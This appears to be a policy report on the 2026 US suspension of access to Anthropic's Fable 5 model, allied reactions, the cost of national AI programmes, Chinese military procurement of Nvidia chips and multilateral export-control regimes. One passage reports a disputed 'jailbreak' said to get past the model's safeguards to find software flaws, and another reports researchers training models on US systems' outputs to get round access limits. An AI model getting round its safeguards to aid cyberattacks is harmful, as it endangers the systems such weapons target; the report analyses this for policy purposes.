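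Export law may also not cover remote use of a model at all. When a customer in Paris uses Fable 5, Anthropic's servers receive the question and send back an answer, but the model's parameters never leave the servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to some remote use. Lawyers cite the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. The bill supports that reading but does not prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt about existing law.

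Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible but asks exactly what the department was controlling. The model's parameters are easiest to treat as controlled technology. But because they stay on Anthropic's servers, controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees, who might include the people needed to fix the problem. The department could instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, which was in dispute.

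No court has ruled on the order. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have it cancelled, but the government withdrew it within weeks, so the judge may have nothing left to decide. Members of Congress raised the precedent for other developers in their 18 June *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The bureau's remote-access rule of November 2026 regulates chips and formally ended the earlier control on model parameters. Any future restriction on a model would therefore need either another letter from the government or a new rule.

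### The disputed danger

*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, says Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the News Times, says he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reporters at both agencies had seen the letter. The most likely explanation for the difference is that he named the general risk, as the regulation requires, without saying how these models created it.

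David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

Anthropic disputed almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique in which the model was asked to read a particular body of code and repair its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. It added that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours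 attacking the safeguards before release without finding a method that defeated them broadly, but conceded that someone probably would find one eventually.

Another possible reason for the cut-off is a report that a group linked to China had obtained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the report rests on a single source.

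Both sides had reasons to be biased. Anthropic had a product to defend and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, though many of them wanted the model back.

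A feud seems to be only part of the explanation. The administration had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, yet on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials were evidently worried about the hacking ability of AI models in general. But they asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, whereas they threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties over one already on sale.

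### Allied reactions and earlier plans

According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended the offer within days. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be shut off overnight. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, cited the episode before the G7 as a warning about relying on American technology. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes talk of an American "kill switch" and new calls for technological sovereignty.

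Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects the phrase in *The Anthropic episode*. In Christakis's view, the order may have been a legitimate response to a security problem or an excessive one, but it was not a deliberate move against Europe. This seems right about 12 June, because American customers lost access too. The distinction matters because a deliberate cut-off should raise allies' estimate of the risk much more than a clumsy decision should. The letter of 26 June is better evidence of how Washington ranks its allies, because by then officials had had two weeks to choose whom to readmit, and they chose American organisations.

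Allied governments' practical concern was cyber defence. Chatham House reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Allied agencies that might have used the model to find weaknesses in their countries' hospitals and power grids had to wait for access.

Whether the cut-off changed what governments did is much less clear. The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. The EU's main goals date from early 2025. The Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, that February, and in April it set a target of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The United Arab Emirates has been investing heavily since early 2024, and Britain adopted its AI plan in January 2025. By the time of the cut-off, most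 G20 members had a budget for national AI.

The June cut-off therefore mostly gave governments an argument for plans they had already made. Fear may still have played a part, since those plans fit the prediction from Clayton and colleagues' model that countries will hedge before anyone cuts them off. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had already put many friendly states in a group with limited access to chips.

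The clearest new development concerned access to foreign models rather than building models at home. The G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which chosen countries would keep access to the most advanced systems. Companies also saw a commercial opening. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the Japanese developer Sakana, which advertised its product as free of export-control risk. Larger changes may still come. Governments set budgets a year or more ahead, so five months is too short to see such changes.

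The episode was awkward for Washington because the administration wanted other countries to buy complete packages of American chips, cloud services and models. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order damaged that sales campaign just as foreign interest in AI sovereignty was growing. Lifting the controls repaired only some of the damage because Lutnick kept the power to restore them.

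### The cost of training a leading model

The cost of the final training run, counting hardware and energy, has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Training a leading model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projections for late 2027 range from $1 billion to $3 billion.

These figures include only a share of the computers' price, based on how much of their working life each model uses, but a country starting from nothing has to buy the computers outright. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. The country also needs experienced researchers, who are scarce and can usually earn more in California.

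Falling costs help those who are content to follow. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which cuts the cost by a factor of about 2.8 a year. A rough formula shows how far behind a smaller programme would be. Let F be the cost of today's leading training run, B the amount a country can spend, g the yearly growth in the leaders' costs, and a the yearly fall in the cost of a fixed ability. A leading model from t years ago cost F ÷ g^t when it was new and would cost F ÷ (g × a)^t to match today. Setting that equal to B gives:

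t = ln(F ÷ B) ÷ ln(g × a)

With g between 2.4 and 3.5 and a at 2.8, a country that spends a tenth as much as the leaders would be 12 to 14 months behind, and one that spends a hundredth as much would be 24 to 29 months behind. For a sixteenfold disadvantage, the formula gives 15 to 17 months, not far from the 13 months the Institute for Progress calculated for China.

The formula overstates what small programmes can achieve, because it leaves out salaries and the cost of failed experiments and assumes that knowledge of better methods spreads freely. It also assumes that the country keeps raising its spending as fast as the leaders do. With a fixed budget, the country would fall steadily further behind. Even so, the formula explains why a middle-sized state can have a useful model of its own but no realistic chance of having the best one.

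### What national programmes have bought

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published its Sovereign AI Index in April 2026. As Woodward and Rogoyski summarise it, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading AI, and all 50 top-ranked models come from them. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of the investment that other governments have disclosed. About 70% of the projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The index concludes that a national data centre built to avoid dependence on American cloud companies mostly shifts that dependence to another part of the American supply chain.

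Five programmes illustrate the range:

| | Main elements | What remains foreign |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | InvestAI, with four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each | The processors, mostly Nvidia's |
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion reportedly invested at home and abroad, a planned 5-gigawatt campus, the Falcon open-weight models | American chips, with conditions attached |
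| India | Sarvam's models for Indian languages, used in health and education | Chips and some of the money |
| Japan | Domestic models and computing as a fallback for selected uses | Much of the supply chain |
| United Kingdom | Twentyfold growth in public computing power by 2030, a £750 million supercomputer, a national open-weight model | Leading models and the chips |

The European gigafactories will be large by European standards, but together they would have 400,000 to 500,000 processors, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already at a single American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry, which raises the cost of training. The gigafactories would be of little use if Washington refused to license the processors. The package could give Europe control over its data and keep existing services running through a dispute,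 but it cannot secure a supply of new chips.

The Emirates have taken the opposite approach and moved closer to the United States. They accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China, and in return can expect large quantities of American chips. The November 2026 rule presumes approval for most deliveries there, which suggests that the arrangement is working. It would work less well if relations worsened, because the campus would still depend on American hardware and law.

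India has set a more modest goal and may get more for its money. Sarvam's models can be useful without beating Anthropic's if they serve people whose languages American developers neglect. Those services would keep running after a cut-off, at least on machines that India already has.

Britain is a good test of the limits on other countries' AI programmes because it has strong researchers and a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute. DeepMind began in London, but it belongs to Google's parent company and its best models are American products. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what one leading training cluster uses. British officials do not claim that they can match the leaders.

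Nobody has shown that any state besides the United States and China is close to producing leading models independently, which seriously limits self-sufficiency as a response to being denied access. Governments can become more willing to build their own AI and still buy most of the same technology from the same companies.

### Ways to insure against another cut-off

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guarantees of access like those they already seek for energy and weapons. A guarantee would include published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation and exemptions for allies. It costs little and is the only remedy that lets a country keep using the best models. If one had existed in June, allied cyber agencies might have appeared in the annex to Lutnick's second letter, or kept their access throughout.

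Guarantees of access are hard to enforce. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped, because the company was obeying its own government. A promise from Washington would offer more protection, but few presidents would give up the power to stop exports on security grounds. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives Washington a reason to keep its word, but the same reason did not prevent the cut-off on 12 June.

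If a government stores a model's parameters in its own country and has the machines there to run it, no foreign official can switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a basic national capacity for sensitive work would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than training a model. Even so, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. At $40,000 each, roughly the price of Nvidia's B300, the chips for one such installation would cost about $2.6 million, and a whole government would need many installations.

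Countries can share that cost. Ten states could buy a $4 billion cluster for $400 million each, although they would have to agree in advance on who uses it in a crisis. India's supercomputer shows how complicated such arrangements can become, since the Emirates are paying for it and the chips are American. Pooling also does not help states that cannot get licences to import new chips, although ten states may bargain harder than one.

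Domestically run computing is useful only with a good model to run on it. American developers normally don't release the parameters of their best models, so the fallback is usually an open-weight model, and the strongest of those are mostly Chinese. They are also cheap. After the cut-off, Gordon (2026) compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at $3.48 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), with Fable 5, at $50. The Chinese model was weaker, but its output cost about a fourteenth as much.

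American chip controls helped to create this alternative. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) attributes China's emphasis on spreading cheap open-weight models largely to those controls. A shortage of chips makes it hard to serve millions of foreign users from Chinese data centres, but foreigners can run a published model on their own machines. The controls therefore slowed Chinese chipmaking but also gave third countries some protection against American control of models. The Chinese models are a form of foreign availability, though only for older or less demanding uses, and foreigners often run them on Nvidia chips.

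CEPA, a think tank, argues that open models attract customers because no country can suddenly ban them. This is true of copies that customers have already downloaded, but less true of future versions. China's government is reportedly considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models, according to Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*. A country that switched from American models to Chinese ones could then also be cut off from new versions.

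The US government might also cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, reports that it was considering limits on them drew protests from start-ups and from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were pressing for limits. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the models instead of relying on a website or cloud service for them.

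A stored copy would also fall further behind the newest models each year if no one updated it. Kimi K3 was already well behind the best closed models at hacking when British and American testers examined it that month. Anyone with the parameters can also remove the safeguards, so the same release helps attackers. An open-weight fallback would still support the many defensive tasks that do not need the newest model, such as sorting alerts or deciding which software to patch first. It would be a poor substitute if the main danger were a new kind of attack that only the newest models could find in time.

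The best protection is probably a combination of measures. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, holding an open-weight model at home, and regularly practising the switch to it. This resembles the partial hedge in the earlier worked example. A hospital or bank that had prepared this way would have used a slightly worse model for eighteen days in June.

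### Whether national programmes are worth the money

Critics argue that most of this spending will be wasted, because the chips in a large cluster lose value quickly and, by the time a government has trained a model, the leading developers have built better ones. The Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, argues that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI that already exists. Woodward and Rogoyski think that for a poorer state, a pound spent patching and monitoring vital systems almost certainly buys more protection than a pound spent training a model, because attackers still get in mostly through ordinary weaknesses.

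There is also a cost to everyone else, because national programmes can feed the fragmentation loop that Clayton and colleagues describe.

Supporters of national programmes can use the same model to argue that even a mediocre fallback gets a customer better terms from its supplier. A programme can also produce models for languages that commercial developers neglect, and engineers who can test foreign models. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs only a few million dollars, so the criticism that programmes waste money applies mainly to the large training clusters.

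Others doubt that countries need much protection against being cut off, because controls on AI models may fail as controls on encryption did. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, because people could copy the software and publish the methods. Encryption programs ran on ordinary computers, however, whereas a leading AI model needs expensive machines and its developer can keep the parameters secret. Even controls that eventually fail can harm the excluded countries for a year or two while AI abilities are improving quickly.

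A government that wants to keep essential services running during a dispute can do so with existing models and a moderate amount of money, but one that wants to match the leaders in AI will probably spend billions and still depend on American chips.

The programmes also fragment the chip market less than their slogans suggest, because most of the money goes to American suppliers. A European gigafactory full of Nvidia processors adds to Nvidia's sales and becomes another large customer whose purchases the US government can license. Fragmentation is more likely in models and cloud services, where a government can switch to an open-weight system without building a chip factory.

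## Procurement records: who can field military AI

A country that cannot train a leading AI model may still be able to put AI into its drones and command posts. The best public evidence comes from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). For many purchases, PLA units publish online tenders inviting companies to bid, and sometimes a later notice naming the winner. Researchers have collected thousands of these documents to learn what the PLA wants to buy and whether American export controls stop those purchases.

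### What Chinese units ask for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on the largest published collection, with more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Units wanted software to track ships and submarines, predict political unrest, make and detect deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most budgets were small, many deadlines were only three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system, which suggests experimentation. The total includes loosely related purchases, such as virtual-reality equipment.

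The suppliers are often ordinary companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI contracts awarded in the same two years to 1,560 organisations. Of the 338 that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, though state-owned companies and institutions with defence ties filled 11 of the top 15 places. A blacklist of traditional arms makers would therefore miss most of the repeat winners, which is a problem for American officials trying to separate civilian from military buyers.

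WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concentrates on hardware. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name particular AI chips:

| Nvidia chip | Records naming it | Under country-wide American controls since |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | October 2022 |
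| A800 | 70 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | October 2023 |

These counts mix purchases from before and after the controls, so they do not measure evasion. According to *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (The New York Times, 2026), the records also show that suppliers agreed to deliver the chips, but not that the chips arrived.

Some purchases went through, mostly by universities that do military research. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025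 and January 2026. At about $30,000 a chip, the buyers do not seem to have paid an enormous premium.

The quantities are usually small. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. A cyber unit wanted four servers with A100s that could run a password-cracking program. The largest contract WireScreen found was worth about $55 million, for a 474-node computing cluster at the National University of Defense Technology. That is about $116,000 a node, well below the price of a server with eight H100s, so most of the nodes were probably less powerful machines.

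Requests for AI models most often name DeepSeek. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of DeepSeek documents over six months, a tiny number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Other notices cover models from several developers. One from October 2024 was for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, and one from January 2026 was for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

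None of these studies establishes what share of the PLA's AI chips is Chinese. McFaul and Bresnick found that many tenders require domestic technology, but they could not measure how much American hardware the PLA uses. 100 Trust, one of the larger winners of DeepSeek contracts, builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips and advertises this. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation says that military suppliers are moving to domestic chips. Reuters found demand for Huawei chips among military buyers but could not confirm the shift. A server's Chinese brand doesn't show that its chips are Chinese, since WireScreen found units asking for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands.

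Public tenders are also an unrepresentative sample of PLA purchases. The PLA uses them partly to reach companies that have never worked for it, while classified programmes buy in secret. Those programmes might use fewer American chips because of security rules, or more because they have the money and the best smuggling contacts. After 2022, a cautious unit might also have described the performance it wanted without naming a restricted chip. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests had led to working systems. The congressional report that IANS describes identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

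### How much computing power each use needs

Military uses of AI differ enormously in the hardware they require:

| Use | Example | Approximate hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Software on a drone or missile | Recognising a vehicle and steering towards it | One small module drawing up to 25 watts |
| Analysis and planning in a command centre | Summarising intelligence reports with DeepSeek-R1 | One server with eight data-centre chips |
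| Training a leading model | DeepSeek-V3, in 2024 | 2,048 chips for about two months; the largest developers now use 100,000 or more |

A drone that loses its radio link to jamming can still hit a target if it can recognise the target with its own camera. Models that do this are small. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a module costing about $250, performs at most 67 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance is therefore at most 536 (67 × 8), well below 1,600, the lowest American threshold for data-centre chips. Sanctions on particular countries can still cover such modules, but manufacturers sell them in large numbers for robots and cameras, and Ukrainian investigators have found Jetson modules in Russian attack drones.

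Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, supports tighter controls but accepts that several military uses, particularly those based on computer vision, may not need advanced chips. Training a vision model takes only a few data-centre chips, and the finished model can go into any number of drones.

Chinese military researchers also want to put language models on drones. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models each have 671 billion parameters, which makes both too large for small aircraft. Some of the papers that the Jamestown Foundation reviewed describe R1 as too large but treat V3 as a compact alternative. A drone could carry only a much smaller model, perhaps one trained on the larger model's answers. The papers also report unstable results, including overly aggressive choices of target.

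In a command centre, memory is usually what decides how many chips a unit needs, because the chips have to hold the whole model:

Memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

DeepSeek-R1 uses one byte for most of its parameters, so it needs about 671 gigabytes. Eight Nvidia H20s with 96 gigabytes each provide 768, which leaves some room for the text that the model is processing. This matches three PLA requests for at least eight H20s to run R1, described in Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each it needs 140 gigabytes, which two H100s can hold. (That model was probably a version of Llama, which the American company Meta had published and DeepSeek had trained further.)

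If the PLA gave a thousand command centres one of these eight-chip servers each, it would need 8,000 H20s, about half a per cent of the roughly 1.5 million that Chinese companies bought legally. Controls on data-centre chips therefore cannot keep language models out of Chinese command centres, though they can limit work that needs more computing power, such as searching video from many satellites at once, simulating nuclear explosions, or running thousands of copies of a model to look for software flaws. Demand for computing power to find software flaws is likely to grow as AI systems work for longer without human help.

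Training is another matter. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The laboratory's sixteen H100s would have needed about twenty years:

2,788,000 ÷ 16 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 20

Today's leading models need far more computing power than V3 did. Even with eight chips in every node, the defence university's cluster would have had about 3,800 chips, less than 4% of the number in a 100,000-chip cluster.

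### Whether the controls reach the PLA

Nvidia cites the small quantities in its defence. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare". The 100,000 figure is true of training but irrelevant to a unit that wants to run a finished model or crack passwords. The claim about domestic supply is exaggerated, since Huawei's customers already want more AI chips than it can make. Still, a small part of Huawei's output would probably cover the armed forces' needs if Beijing gave them priority.

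PLA units nonetheless keep asking for Nvidia chips. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, attributes the demand to the poorer performance of Chinese chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Another reason is probably that a laboratory with years of programs written for Nvidia chips would have to rewrite and retest them for Huawei's.

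The controls have made direct purchases harder. John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's study, says that some tenders failed after 2022, that units lowered their technical requirements, and that the military needed about a year to find new channels. The PLA's logistics force, for example, signed a contract worth about $2.8 million to rent chip time from a commercial Chinese data centre. Washington's remote-access rule gives American officials no practical way to see what a military customer runs on hardware already inside China.

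McFaul and Bresnick make a better argument for the controls, that slowing the PLA's suppliers slows the PLA. The most capable Chinese models come from commercial developers, many of which trained them on American chips. If those developers have fewer chips, their models improve more slowly, and so does whatever the PLA builds on them. The controls can work this way even if nobody intercepts a shipment of sixteen chips, but only if the PLA gains something important from having the newest model. That is easier to believe for cyber attacks than for translating documents.

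The delay may be short. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warns that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind American ones in cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can write complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so the example mostly supports the usual estimate. But Zhipu published the model's parameters, so the PLA could download it as soon as anyone else.

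Researchers can also get around restrictions on American models by training their own systems on the models' answers. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers doing this with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). The resulting models are small and specialised, and they can run on local machines. A developer that blocks Chinese accounts still cannot recall answers already copied into a training set.

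Bresnick calls the controls a delaying tactic that gives the American armed forces more time. That seems right for systems that depend on the newest models. The controls cause almost no delay for drones, and for ordinary staff work in a command centre they probably cause a few months of trouble with suppliers.

### Allied forces and a disabled cloud

Allied forces can usually buy American military AI, but they cannot be sure of keeping it. In 2025, for example, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system combines data from many sensors and helps officers choose targets. Many allies also keep military data with American cloud companies and rely on American satellites.

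In 2025 Microsoft restricted an Israeli military customer's access to its cloud and AI services. Press investigations had reported in August that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, announced on 25 September that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The same news organisations reported that Unit 8200 had by then moved the data out and was planning to put it in Amazon's cloud.

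After losing Microsoft as a supplier, Unit 8200 turned to Amazon, another American company. This was possible because Microsoft had acted alone. An order from the US government would have bound Amazon too, and no other country has cloud companies of the same size. Israel had already tried to guard against a company cutting off service. Its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon reportedly forbids them to deny service to particular parts of the Israeli state, but such a clause could not override American law.

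For about a week in March 2025, the US government stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended Ukraine's access to US-funded commercial satellite images. European governments and companies could replace only part of the lost intelligence and images. The interruption was too short to test whether Ukraine could have adapted, but it gave European governments a military reason to buy more satellites, in addition to their civil programmes for AI.

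Foreign hosting can also make a force safer. Ukraine developed its own battlefield information system, Delta, and chose to run parts of it on servers abroad, where Russian missiles could not hit them. In 2023, Ukraine was in greater danger of losing a data centre at home than of having a friendly country switch one off.

Germany's armed forces chose a compromise in 2025, when their IT company ordered a version of Google's cloud that runs in its own data centres without any connection to Google. Google could not switch such a system off remotely, but the system would slowly go out of date without updates, like a stored open-weight model. A small state can therefore protect its existing military AI at fairly low cost and build drones that recognise targets, but it cannot be sure of getting next year's best model for finding software flaws. Allied cyber agencies discovered this in June 2026,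 when they lost the prospect of using Mythos.

### Whether technology policy has changed military planning

China and the United States were both planning for military AI years before the 2022 chip controls. In 2014, the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, which relied heavily on autonomous systems. China's 2017 national AI plan called for AI in military command and equipment. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of using technological innovation to seek absolute military superiority, and warned of a widening technological gap. CSET's earlier study *Harnessed Lightning* found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records, mostly from 2020.

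Growth in Chinese defence spending did not obviously change in response to the controls either. The official budget grew by 7.5% in 2019, 7.1% in 2022 and 7.2% in each of the next three years. The budget is weak evidence, because it omits much military research and has no separate figure for AI. The military could have moved billions of yuan from tanks to computing without changing the total.

The controls seem to have influenced how the PLA plans to run AI more than what it wants to use AI for. Military researchers praise DeepSeek because it needs less computing power and can run on Huawei's chips, and the Jamestown Foundation found that they present this as a gain in technological sovereignty. The PLA might have chosen DeepSeek anyway, since it was cheap, capable and popular throughout China. But the researchers' emphasis on running it without foreign hardware is what one would expect if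 the PLA thought its supplies could be cut off.

In its annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon said that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap in language models during 2024, according to DefenseScoop. The Pentagon has also warned for years about military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes, and CSET's contract data support that concern.

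American military spending is harder to connect to Chinese self-sufficiency. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years. Officials justified it by pointing out that China had more ships, missiles and troops. They were also learning from the war in Ukraine. China would have had the same ships and missiles even if it still bought all its chips from Nvidia, so Replicator would probably have gone ahead anyway.

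The purchasing records suggest one way technology policy intensifies the rivalry. China's armed forces ask for American chips, researchers publish the requests, and members of Congress use them to demand tighter controls. WireScreen briefed the administration and congressional staff in May 2026, and the chairman of the House's China committee cited its findings as proof that controls were necessary. Tighter controls then give the PLA another reason to require Chinese hardware. So far this cycle has produced more trade restrictions and more rules about what the Chinese military may buy, but no clear change in either side's war plans, most of which are secret.

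## The record of the multilateral control regimes

Refusing to sell a product achieves little if the buyer can get it from another country. The four multilateral control regimes exist to prevent this by getting supplier states to control the same goods. They are not based on a treaty, they carry no penalties, and every decision needs all members to agree, so they are easier to weaken than American law. If self-sufficiency produces new suppliers that erode export controls, the regimes should be among the first controls to weaken.

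### What the regimes depend on

Besides agreeing on common lists, the members of a regime tell each other which sales they have refused. Almost all the regimes have a "no undercut" rule, under which a member must consult any government that has refused a sale before approving the same sale (Brockmann 2019, *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*). Otherwise, when one government refused a sale, the order would go to an exporter in another country. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime that covers semiconductors, has a weaker rule that only requires a member to inform the government that refused.

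The regimes cannot compel non-members to adopt their controls. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every state to have export controls against weapons of mass destruction, and many non-members go further by voluntarily copying the regimes' control lists. They have less reason to do so if they think the members are protecting a commercial or military lead.

Self-sufficiency could damage each of these conditions:

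| What the regimes need | How self-sufficiency could remove it |
|---|---|
| Few suppliers, nearly all of them members | A state that has learned to make the product sells it from outside the group |
| Lists that every member accepts | Members object to controlling goods that outsiders sell freely |
| Shared information about refusals and sales | Buyers with a supplier at home stop applying for foreign licences |
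| Outsiders who believe that the aim is non-proliferation | States that were refused goods because of a rivalry reject the whole system |

Brockmann does not expect export controls to stop a determined state with even a modest industrial base. Controls can make a weapons programme slower and more expensive and alert other governments to it, so a programme that succeeds anyway is poor evidence that a regime has failed.

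### Suppliers outside the group

Drones are the clearest case of outside suppliers weakening a control. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. China and Israel stayed outside the regime, and by 2019 they were the main exporters of military drones besides the United States. American manufacturers complained that the regime's limits gave their competitors an advantage, and Washington tried to loosen those limits.

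In August 2026 the US Commerce Department relaxed its own export rules for smaller drones, partly because comparable drones were now available worldwide, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*. Exporters can now send most drones that fly for less than three hours and less than 300 kilometres to most countries without a licence. The previous flight-time limit was 30 minutes. The department kept stricter rules for drones with sensitive thermal cameras or navigation equipment, because a buyer could remove the equipment and use it for something else.

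The drone case supports only part of the argument that denying technology is self-defeating. Outside suppliers did weaken the controls, but these accounts do not attribute the Chinese or Israeli drone industry to another country's refusal to supply the technology, and Israel is an American partner. Foreign suppliers can undermine a control regardless of why they entered the market.

Wassenaar, unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has a formal criterion for foreign availability. If non-members sell a product, that counts against adding it to the control list, and members can remove an item that has become common. A Chinese AI chip that sold well abroad would therefore give Wassenaar members an argument against listing similar chips. The argument is hypothetical for now, since Huawei had almost no chips to spare for export in 2026.

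### Designing out and lost information

Designing out American technology threatens the American foreign direct product rule more than it threatens the multilateral regimes. The rule lets Washington block a sale by a foreign factory without the agreement of that factory's government. SIPRI notes in an April 2026 backgrounder on China that this reach has often caused friction with European allies. If manufacturers removed American technology from their products and factories, Washington would again need those governments to agree, which could make multilateral cooperation more important and harder to replace. But European satellite makers found designing out difficult, and it has not yet freed Huawei's AI chips from American law.

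The loss of information is harder to test. A government learns from a licence application who wants a product and why, even if officials approve the sale. Wassenaar members also notify each other of some licences they have granted for sales to non-members. When a Chinese laboratory buys from a Chinese manufacturer, foreign officials get none of this information. But the regimes keep their exchanges confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how much information members have lost.

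Information-sharing was poor long before the chip controls. In 2002, US government auditors found that many members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were not sharing even basic information. Members often keep their best intelligence for close allies. *Export Controls Beyond Security*, a consultancy brief by Mariani, adds that Russia has reportedly used Wassenaar's exchanges to collect intelligence, which would give other members another reason to hold back. These problems have little to do with buyers becoming self-sufficient.

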